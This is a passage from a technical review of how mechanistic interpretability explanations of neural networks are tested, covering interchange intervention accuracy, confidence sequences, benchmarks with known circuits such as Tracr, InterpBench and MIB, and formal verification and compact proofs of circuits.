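The second row is low because most sources that set B1 to 0 differ by 1, and the average gives the faint differences little weight. An IIA of 99% is a fair summary for typical inputs, but it would not show the 0.49 to an engineer whose edits might create faint differences.

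Errors can also grow when researchers simplify in stages, such as from a network to a circuit and then from the circuit to an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the circuit, but the circuit's activations differ from the network's by up to α. The algorithm's error can still exceed α, because a small difference in activations can become a large difference when translated into high-level values. In the equality network, a change in the output from 0 to 0.01 turns a yes into a no. Beckers and colleagues bound the error by α times the largest factor by which the translation magnifies a difference.

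### Low error from an empty description

A low error doesn't make a description useful. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, imagine a laboratory with a causal model in which smoking leads to tar deposits and tar to lung cancer. A second laboratory's simpler model links smoking directly to a health index. As an abstraction of the first model, it has an error of about 0.385. The trivial model that merges all states into one has an error of zero.

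The empty model gets a perfect score because the usual measure compares results in high-level terms and ignores any detail lost in translation. Zennaro and colleagues add a measure of lost information, which translates the high-level result back down and compares it with the low-level one, so the empty model no longer scores perfectly by default. Two further measures spread a high-level intervention evenly over the low-level interventions that correspond to it, though some of those low-level interventions may make no physical sense.

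The choice of measure affects which description looks best. In a simulation with a larger health model, the researchers picked one description for its low error in the usual sense and another for losing little information. The first predicted the health index to within 0.01, and the second to within 0.12. But the second was much better at estimating how likely smokers were to have a car accident. The true probability was 0.77, and the first description gave 0.34 while the second gave 0.68.

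How accurately a description predicts also depends on the interventions used to choose it. When Zennaro and colleagues chose a description by its performance on all causal interventions, its predictions about lung cancer were off by 0.22 to 0.28. When they considered only interventions on each variable's direct causes, the error fell to 0.12 to 0.18. The wider set had led to a compromise that was less accurate for the one intervention whose effect they wanted to predict.

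IIA has a similar weakness. A description with only an input and an output has no intermediate variable to swap, so it scores 1 on any network that always answers correctly. Reports of IIA scores therefore need to state which variables the description contains and which of them the researchers swapped.

### Splitting the inputs

Even a well-chosen average doesn't show which inputs cause the errors. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a method for finding them. It builds on the 2020 study of BERT, which looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The method has four steps:

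1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the description.
2. Choose a high-level variable and search for activations that may encode it, for instance with DAS. If the IIA is above chance but well below 1, continue.
3. Try every swap between two inputs in a sample, in both directions, and link the two inputs if both swaps have the predicted effect. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, set it aside, and repeat if necessary. The remaining inputs are those the description handles badly.
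4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs. The features it relies on may show what the groups have in common.

Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally infeasible in general, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time as long as the share of linked pairs stays high enough.

#### Recovering a formula

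The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of six symbols, t0 to t5. The correct answer depends on three comparisons:

- o1 is true if t2 differs from t4.
- o2 is true if t0 differs from t5.
- o3 is true if t1 equals t3.

The answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3". The researchers began with a description whose only variable was the answer. Using DAS, they found the answer encoded almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, as expected. They also found a direction with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier position, in layer 7.

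At this earlier position, the swaps divided the inputs into two groups, one where "o1 and o2" was always false and one where it was always true. We would see this split if the position encoded only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer is the same as o3, so swapping o3 has the same effect as swapping the answer. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, such a position would score 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured value.

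The split therefore suggested adding "o1 and o2" to the description as a variable, o4. Using DAS, the researchers found o4 encoded almost perfectly at a later position and less well at an earlier one in layer 5. When they split the inputs again using the weaker match, they got a group in which o1 was always false, which suggested that o1 was a separate variable. After two rounds, they had recovered every part of the formula.

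The recovery was not fully automatic. One of the classifiers used to characterise the groups received the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, so the researchers had already supplied the right variables. A second classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, largely agreed with it. The researchers also conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". The strong match for o4 supports this, but they report searches only for o1 to o4, not for the intermediate variables of that formula.

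#### Language models

In another test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. According to the description, the model works out the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The description worked well mainly for questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90% on new inputs from these four positions and 98% on inputs chosen by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features. Other researchers had already found by hand that the description was weak in the middle of the list, but here the pattern came directly from the links.

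A result with Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. The researchers looked for a subspace that encoded the language spoken in a city, and their best candidate had an IIA of 14.3% on new pairs. They then split the inputs into a group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. The same problem affects the group in the logic task where "o1 and o2" is true, because the answer there is always true.

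A high score within a group is therefore informative only if many of the swaps should change the answer, so we need to count those swaps separately, as we did for the equality network. We can then restrict the claim to that group or add a variable that explains the split. Either way, we need to test the new claim on fresh inputs, because we chose the group for its high score on the old ones.

### What 180 successes out of 200 can show

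Suppose 180 of 200 random swaps succeed. The IIA in this sample is 0.9, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from roughly 0.85 to 0.93. If we drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

This holds only if the swaps are independent. If we take 15 inputs and try every swap between two of them, we get 210 swaps, but a single unusual input appears in 28 of them, so the interval is too narrow.

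We also have to decide on 200 swaps in advance. Suppose a researcher instead checks the interval after every 20 swaps and stops as soon as it looks good enough. The interval she stops at is no longer a valid 95% interval, because she has had up to ten chances to get a lucky result. The probability that at least one of ten such intervals misses the true value is about 19%, not 5%, and if she could keep checking forever, one would certainly miss it.

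A sample also cannot rule out rare failures. The earlier description of the equality network fails on about 1% of swaps, so about 14% of samples of 200 swaps would contain no failure. A guarantee that covers every input requires a proof.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses early stopping with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with probability at least 95% all of these intervals contain the true value. We can therefore check after every swap and stop whenever we like. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After n swaps, the interval extends on either side of the observed score by

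√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²).

The values of δₙ for all n add up to 0.05. For 180 successes out of 200, the interval is 0.71 to 1, much wider than before. One reason is that the formula doesn't account for how much the results vary, and they vary little when most swaps succeed.

A better version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true score, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the result of each swap, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. Each result B multiplies her money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is the size of her bet and depends only on earlier results. If m is correct, the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so we reject m if she does. The interval consists of the values we have not rejected.

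Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would normally change what the average measures, so some draws must still come from the original distribution, and each result gets a weight. For example, an intervention drawn twice as often as originally planned counts half as much. When researchers compare several descriptions, they also need to account for luck, which partly explains the best of ten scores. One remedy is to allow each of the ten intervals only a 0.5% chance of error.

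#### What the experiments found

To test the method, Asiaee ran 500 evaluations, checking the 95% betting interval after every ten samples and stopping if it excluded a chosen value. The intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of runs.

Another experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the units. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best smaller network, which kept 256 units, agreed with the original 69% of the time. When the chance was 10%, the same smaller network agreed 99% of the time. Either figure would be misleading without the swap probability.

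Under the milder swaps, the betting method needed 64 samples to establish that agreement was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,141. The choice of method also affected a comparison between two ways of shrinking the network, whose scores differed by 0.033. With the simple method's margin of error of 0.067, that difference could have been chance, but the betting method's margin of 0.016 ruled this out.

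Asiaee also tested proposed circuits in GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John. Each test ran the model on an altered prompt, replaced the circuit's activations with those from the normal prompt, and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name this restored. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored 96% to 97% on average, and 102 to 118 samples were enough to establish a score of at least 90%. The score is capped at 100%, so a swap that pushes the preference above its normal level counts as perfect.

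Targeting likely failures did not save time in these experiments. In one comparison with five runs per method, random sampling took a median of 88 samples to show that a poor description scored below 0.70, while the two targeted methods took 118 and 201. To show that a better description scored at least 0.90, random sampling took 1,217 samples, and the targeted methods took 1,708 and 3,800.

A valid interval shows how precisely we know a particular score under a particular distribution. Asiaee acknowledges that the score may still measure the wrong thing, or the description may miss the causal structure of interest.

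### Comparing networks without stating the algorithm

Sometimes it is enough to know that two networks work in the same way. If a small model and a large one do, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to both. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to state the shared algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test approximates this as follows:

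1. Find the parts of each network that don't matter for the behaviour, and alter them to make variants that should still work in the same way.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, and the reverse.
3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.
4. Repeat with many variants of both networks.

If the two networks work alike, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then 1, and it falls to 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

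To test whether congruity tracks differences between algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, so it can reflect partial similarity.

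They then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found similar circuits within each family and different ones between them. But models in the same family share training data and much of their architecture, which could make their activations similar even without a shared algorithm. The experiment with known algorithms is better evidence for the method because the networks for each algorithm varied in architecture.

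The test also relies on some interpretability work to find out which parts of a network don't matter. For the language models, the earlier circuit studies provided this information. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations only up to an error that grows with the variety of networks that fit each interpretation. An interpretation as vague as "it gives the right answer" fits networks of every kind, so similar activations then guarantee very little.

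### Substitute models with error terms

Another approach is to build a second model that is easier to understand, and track what it misses. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing does this for language models. The researchers train a large set of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers, then replace the layers with these features. In an 18-layer model, the largest substitute's top next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time.

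To study a single prompt, they add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the features' output. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The substitute then reproduces the original output on that prompt exactly. The match would be exact however poor the features were, so it is not evidence for the explanation. It is more informative to measure how much of the influence on the output passes through the features and how much through the unexplained error terms.

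An error term measured on one input can also be wrong after an intervention. Before its last ReLU, the equality network computes |p − q| − 0.99(p + q). Suppose a substitute computes only |p − q|. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so p and q are 1. The network's value is −1.98 and the substitute's is 0, which makes the error term −1.98. Now we set H1 and H2 to 0, as if the first pair matched:

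| Model | Value before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.01 | No |
| Substitute without the error term | 1 | No |
| Substitute with the old error term | −0.98 | Yes |

The error term made the substitute match the original model exactly on the original input, but it also caused the wrong prediction about the intervention. Anthropic's researchers therefore test their explanations by changing features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the substitute predicts.

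## Testing the methods on networks whose algorithm is known

If distributed alignment search (DAS) finds no subspace for a variable in a language model, the search may have failed or the model may not have the variable. We can tell which only if we already know the network's algorithm. We know it for the hand-built equality network, but that network is too simple to test methods designed for transformers. Researchers obtain larger examples by compiling a program into weights or by training a network to follow a chosen algorithm.

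### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each position in a text separately, as an MLP layer does. The other moves information between positions, as an attention head does.

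One example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, meaning the tokens, their positions and a constant. The other two are for is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP layer fills in is_x, and an attention head then computes frac_prevs:

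| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We therefore know where each variable is and what should happen if we change it. If we set is_x to 1 at the "a", the fractions become 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. One of the input coordinates also records whether the token is "x", but changing it after the MLP layer has no effect, because the attention head reads only is_x. A probe would do equally well on either coordinate, but a method that looks for causes should identify is_x.

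In a compiled network, unlike a trained one, most weights are zero and every variable keeps its own coordinates in every layer, even those that don't use it. A method could therefore succeed on a compiled network by inspecting single coordinates, which seldom works in a trained network.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by using a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the matrix so that the compressed model would reproduce the original's final output and the output of every layer. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The original had a separate coordinate for each position a token could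 move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. Compression made the weights more realistic, but the researchers no longer knew exactly how the network encoded its variables.

### Training a network to match an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses swaps to train the network itself. We choose a high-level description H, one of its variables V, and the part P of the network N that should encode V. For each base input b and source input s, we make the same swap in both systems and penalise any difference between their outputs:

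L_swap = Σ ℓ( H(b; V from s), N(b; P from s) ), summed over all pairs (b, s).

H(b; V from s) is the description's output on b when V is set to its value on s, and N(b; P from s) is the network's output on b when P is set to its value on s. The function ℓ is a standard loss, such as cross-entropy. If L_swap is zero over all pairs, the description with V as its only intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network. DAS also trains on swaps, but it adjusts only a rotation, not the network's weights.

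The paper's small example is a network for the logical "and" of two inputs, X1 and X2. It has two hidden units:

- h1 = 0.45 × X1 + 0.05 × X2
- h2 = 0.05 × X1 + 0.50 × X2

The network answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. According to the description, h1 encodes X1 and h2 encodes X2. Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0. If we take h1 from the source, the network should act as though both inputs were 1 and answer yes. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it answers no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. After one training step on a failed swap, all 32 succeed, and the network still gets all four inputs right.

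IIT also changed how larger networks generalised. In one task, a handwritten digit determines which of three other digits is the answer. The researchers kept certain digits out of certain positions during training and put them there in the test. A network trained normally got 99.1% right on the training data and 0% on the test, while one trained with IIT got 93.9% on the test. When IIT didn't also swap values between positions, test accuracy was 0.1%. In another task, BERT answered perfectly after training on additional examples but had a very low IIA. With IIT, accuracy and IIA were both nearly 100% when the researchers assigned the variable to layer 6 or later.

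### Preventing the rest of the network from helping

IIT never swaps parts of the network that have no role in the description, so those parts can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 from a single node that holds x. It also has two spare nodes, which hold x and −x, and it adds both to the output. The spare values cancel on every input, so every answer is right and every swap of the first node has the predicted effect. But if the input is 1 and we replace only the spare node that holds x with its value for input 5, the output rises by 4.

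Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, close this gap with a second loss:

L_strict = Σ ℓ( y_b, N(b; U from s) ), summed over all pairs (b, s).

U is a spare part, meaning one with no role in the description, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. This loss therefore penalizes the network if swapping U changes the answer. The full method, strict interchange intervention training, combines this loss with L_swap and an ordinary loss for wrong answers. A later version swaps a random half of the spare parts at once, because a network can otherwise learn to have one spare part take over when another changes.

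They used the method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified circuit for the earlier task with Mary and John. They evaluated the Mary and John network and 16 of the others, which they had trained until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on validation data.

Networks trained with the strict method are more realistic than compiled ones. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one layer of each kind of network with those of a normally trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the one trained with the strict method.

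However, the known structure doesn't hold under every kind of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set single components to their averages instead of swapping them, those outside the circuit still had almost no effect. But when they set single components to zero, some that should have had no role changed the output, in one network on every input. Setting all the supposedly irrelevant components to their averages at once also caused problems. In the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, no answer was within 0.05 of the correct one, although 84% were within 0.25. The classification networks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider setting activations to zero unreliable. A method that uses zeros, or averages many components at once, could score lower on this benchmark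 for finding real effects.

### Which methods found the true circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding which connections in a network matter. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes or connections it can switch off. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, and a variant averages gradients over several steps to improve the estimate. The score for each network is the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one. ACDC compared with the others as follows:

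| Other method | Chance that an ACDC score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 54% | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients | 56% | 0.099 |

An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits researchers had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so using networks whose algorithm is known made the test more sensitive. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the last row that the averaged-gradient method is as good as ACDC on these tasks. But with only 16 networks, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

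Edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers made the networks. The method depends on gradients, and the researchers found that these networks had very small ones, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores.

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that the methods ranked in a different order on another network trained to follow a known circuit for the Mary and John task. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73 with replacement values from other inputs, and a version with averaged gradients scored 0.81. Replacing each connection and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Yet in GPT-2, the exact method was best at finding small circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact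 method may do worse because it tests connections one at a time and because its slowness led them to run it on fewer examples. One network with a known circuit is too few to explain the reversal, but the result shows that the order of the methods on such a network can differ from their order on an ordinary one.

### Testing hypotheses about ordinary language models

The second part of MIB compares methods for finding variables. Its models are ordinary trained ones, with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Nobody knows their algorithms, so the high-level variables are hypotheses. They include:

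- the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question
- whether adding the last digits of two numbers requires carrying a one
- the country, continent and language of a city

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. To test these steps separately, the researchers use source inputs that differ from the base input in both the letters and the correct position. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D and the source labels them P to S, with the second choice correct only in the source. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce B, whereas replacing the letter should produce Q. For addition, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

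Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four simpler kinds of swap. One replaces the whole activation vector. The other three use a learned mask to choose individual units, features of a sparse autoencoder, or principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The researchers left out examples that the model got wrong. This table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

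| Variable and model | DAS | Units | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position in school science questions, Gemma-2 | 76% (88%) | 63% (80%) | 54% (70%) | 43% (74%) |
| Answer position in school science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75% (85%) | 66% (71%) | 64% (72%) | 48% (62%) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
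| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31% (35%) | 33% (43%) | 32% (44%) | 29% (35%) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS usually did best. Autoencoder features and principal components (not shown in the table) were generally no better than individual units. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions by training on the swaps themselves, while the mask can only choose among autoencoder features that were fixed before the search. A high DAS score also doesn't rule out the dormant pathways described earlier. The comparison therefore shows that DAS is better at producing the predicted outputs, but doesn't establish that it is better at finding the variables a model uses.

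The scores also mean different things for different variables. In the questions about cities, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. DAS did only modestly better for a city's country in Llama-3.1, averaging 58% across layers and 64% in the best layer. For the letter of the correct answer, swapping the whole vector scored 99% or 100% in the best layer of every model tested. This is unsurprising, because a late layer has to contain the answer the model is about to give.

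Mueller and colleagues regard the carry scores for Gemma-2 as chance and those for Llama-3.1 as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that linear methods miss. The scores probably differ because Llama-3.1 reads a number such as 17 as one token, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. In an adder compiled to use a carry, a low score would count against the method, but in these models the carry is only a hypothesis, so a low score could count against either the method or the hypothesis.

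*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which later entries improved on these results. For circuits, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. Methods that used non-linear functions in training were substantially better at finding variables, but these gains are hard to interpret without random-network controls. The benchmark's private test for the Mary and John task uses names that don't appear in the public data, which is one safeguard against overfitted maps.

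### From small networks to large ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", since a method may rely on these models being unusually tidy. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is too strong if the failure comes from how researchers built the test networks, as it may have for edge attribution patching. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have.

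Methods also succeed much more easily on these networks. Each carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. In InterpBench's network for the Mary and John task, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed 99% of the answers, and swapping a component outside it changed almost none. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurements in GPT-2, using the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand and leaving out the first MLP layer, whose role is unclear. Swapping a component in the circuit changed 2.8% of the answers on average, and swapping one outside it changed 0.9%, though some components outside had more effect than some inside. Because these effects are so small and close together, a method that can find the circuit in InterpBench's network may not be able to find the one in GPT-2.

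## Proving the match instead of sampling it

However many swaps we sample, one that we did not try may fail. A proof can rule this out for every input in a stated set. We can write one by hand for the equality network if the two objects in each pair are either equal or differ by at least 0.01 and at most 1. Let p and q be the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. As before, the value before the network's last ReLU is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q). There are three cases:

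- Both are 0. The value is 0, so the answer is yes.
- Exactly one is 0. The value is 0.01 times the other, which is positive, so the answer is no.
- Neither is 0. The value is 0.01 times the larger minus 1.99 times the smaller. This is at most 0.01 − 0.0199, which is negative, so the answer is yes.

The algorithm gives the same answers. If we take H1 and H2 from another permitted input, p becomes the difference within that input's first pair, which is also a permitted value. The same goes for H3, H4 and q. The three cases therefore cover all of the infinitely many interchange interventions on these two groups of units. Without the lower limit of 0.01, the third case could fail, as it did earlier for a difference of 0.001.

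The proof is short because we already know that only p and q matter. For a trained network, we have to discover such facts or have a computer bound the outputs without them. Either way, we have to define exactly the inputs and the property we want to prove, which is hard for most questions about language models.

### Bounding a network with a coarser one

Verifiers are programs that try to prove properties of neural networks automatically. As Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output. For ReLU networks and linear conditions, verifiers can answer exactly, but they often save time by calculating a range that is sure to contain the output.

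The simplest way to find such a range is to apply abstract interpretation with an interval for each unit. Suppose A1 and A2 can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that p = H1 + H2 never exceeds 1.5:

1. A1 − A2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does A2 − A1.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, so H1 and H2 each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum p therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The true maximum is 1, because H1 and H2 are never both positive. The intervals don't record this connection, so they allow H1 = H2 = 1. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier raises a false alarm.

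We can refine the calculation by considering A1 ≥ A2 and A1 < A2 separately. In the first case, A2 − A1 is at most 0, so H2 is 0 and p is at most 1. The second case is the same with the units exchanged, which completes the proof. But each split can double the number of cases, so the proof takes much more computation when many units could be either active or inactive.

Another technique merges neurons into a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. H1 and H2 both increase p, and the inputs are never negative. We can therefore replace the two units with one that uses the larger of their two weights for each input, and count it twice. H1 has weights 1 and −1, and H2 has −1 and 1, so the merged unit has weights 1 and 1:

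p ≤ 2 × ReLU(A1 + A2).

If the right-hand side never exceeded 1.5, neither would p. But the right-hand side is 4 when both inputs are 1, so we run the original network on that input. If p exceeded 1.5 there, we would have found a real violation. Instead, p is 0, so this is a false alarm and we undo the merge. In a larger network, we would undo only the merges that seem responsible for the false alarm and try again, hoping to finish the proof while the network is still small.

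The merged network only has to err on the safe side, so it can be useful in a proof without being a faithful abstraction. For example, the unit ReLU(A1 + A2) doesn't compare the two objects, so it doesn't explain how the network compares them.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check circuits, which here means subsets of a network's components. They define two guarantees:

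- Input robustness: we fix the omitted components at constant values. For every input within a given distance of some chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's.
- Patching robustness: we run the circuit on a chosen example and give the omitted components the values they would have on any input in a continuous region. The output again stays within δ.

The second guarantee resembles causal scrubbing, but it covers every replacement from the region instead of a random sample. To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

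Their search starts with the whole network and removes each component if the guarantee still holds without it. For input robustness, they compared this with a search that checked only sampled inputs, finding 100 circuits per dataset with each method:

| Images | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Components in proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
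| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The components are single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the rest. All the proven circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed. Finding a proven circuit for patching robustness took up to 90 minutes, while the sampled searches took less than a second on average.

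These are image classifiers like those used in an annual verification competition. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also cover only regions around chosen examples. They show that a circuit is enough to reproduce the network's outputs there, but they don't identify the variables it computes.

The researchers also wanted their circuits to be as small as possible, which can mean several things. Suppose a network has six components that compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, so its output is x2. The first three components alone also give x2, and removing any one of them changes the output. But removing both copies of x1 leaves only the first component, which still gives x2.

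Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This is true if we require both guarantees, if the patching region includes the input region, and if any mixture of activations from two inputs is a state that some input produces. The last condition is hard to meet. The equality network violates it because taking H1 from one input and H2 from another can set both to 1, which no single input does. When this condition fails, the proven bounds on the outputs still hold, but the circuit may contain components it doesn't need.

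### Turning an explanation into a proof

Verifiers use a network's weights but no description of the algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether an explanation of the algorithm could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their accuracy over all possible inputs averaged 99.92%.

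Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Most of the proof is the record of the program's calculations, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

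The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. It is practical only for short lists, because each additional number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of small numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than repeated copies of the worst of them would. To show that the model answers correctly on 10, 50, 20, 30, the proof therefore only has to check lists such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, which contain at most three different numbers. The work now grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The proof misses some correct answers because it counts an input as correct only if the model passes all the related checks.

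To get below cubic growth, the researchers also had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They grouped together all numbers sufficiently far below the maximum and assumed the worst of them. They also considered separately the worst effect that the last number could have on the output without going through the attention head. In total they tried 102 proof strategies, of which these are a selection:

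| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The next reduction shortens the proof by a factor of only 16 but lowers accuracy by another 25 points.

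The last column counts unexplained dimensions, the values we would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions about its structure were true. Brute force makes no such assumptions, so we would need to look up 64 output values for each of the 2²⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that compact proofs require understanding. There are exceptions, though. The version with simplified attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the ordinary sub-cubic proof, but at this size it is neither shorter nor tighter.

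They also found that, for the same kind of proof, a more accurate explanation gives a better bound. The simplified version treats attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and the proven accuracy was higher where this was closer to the truth.

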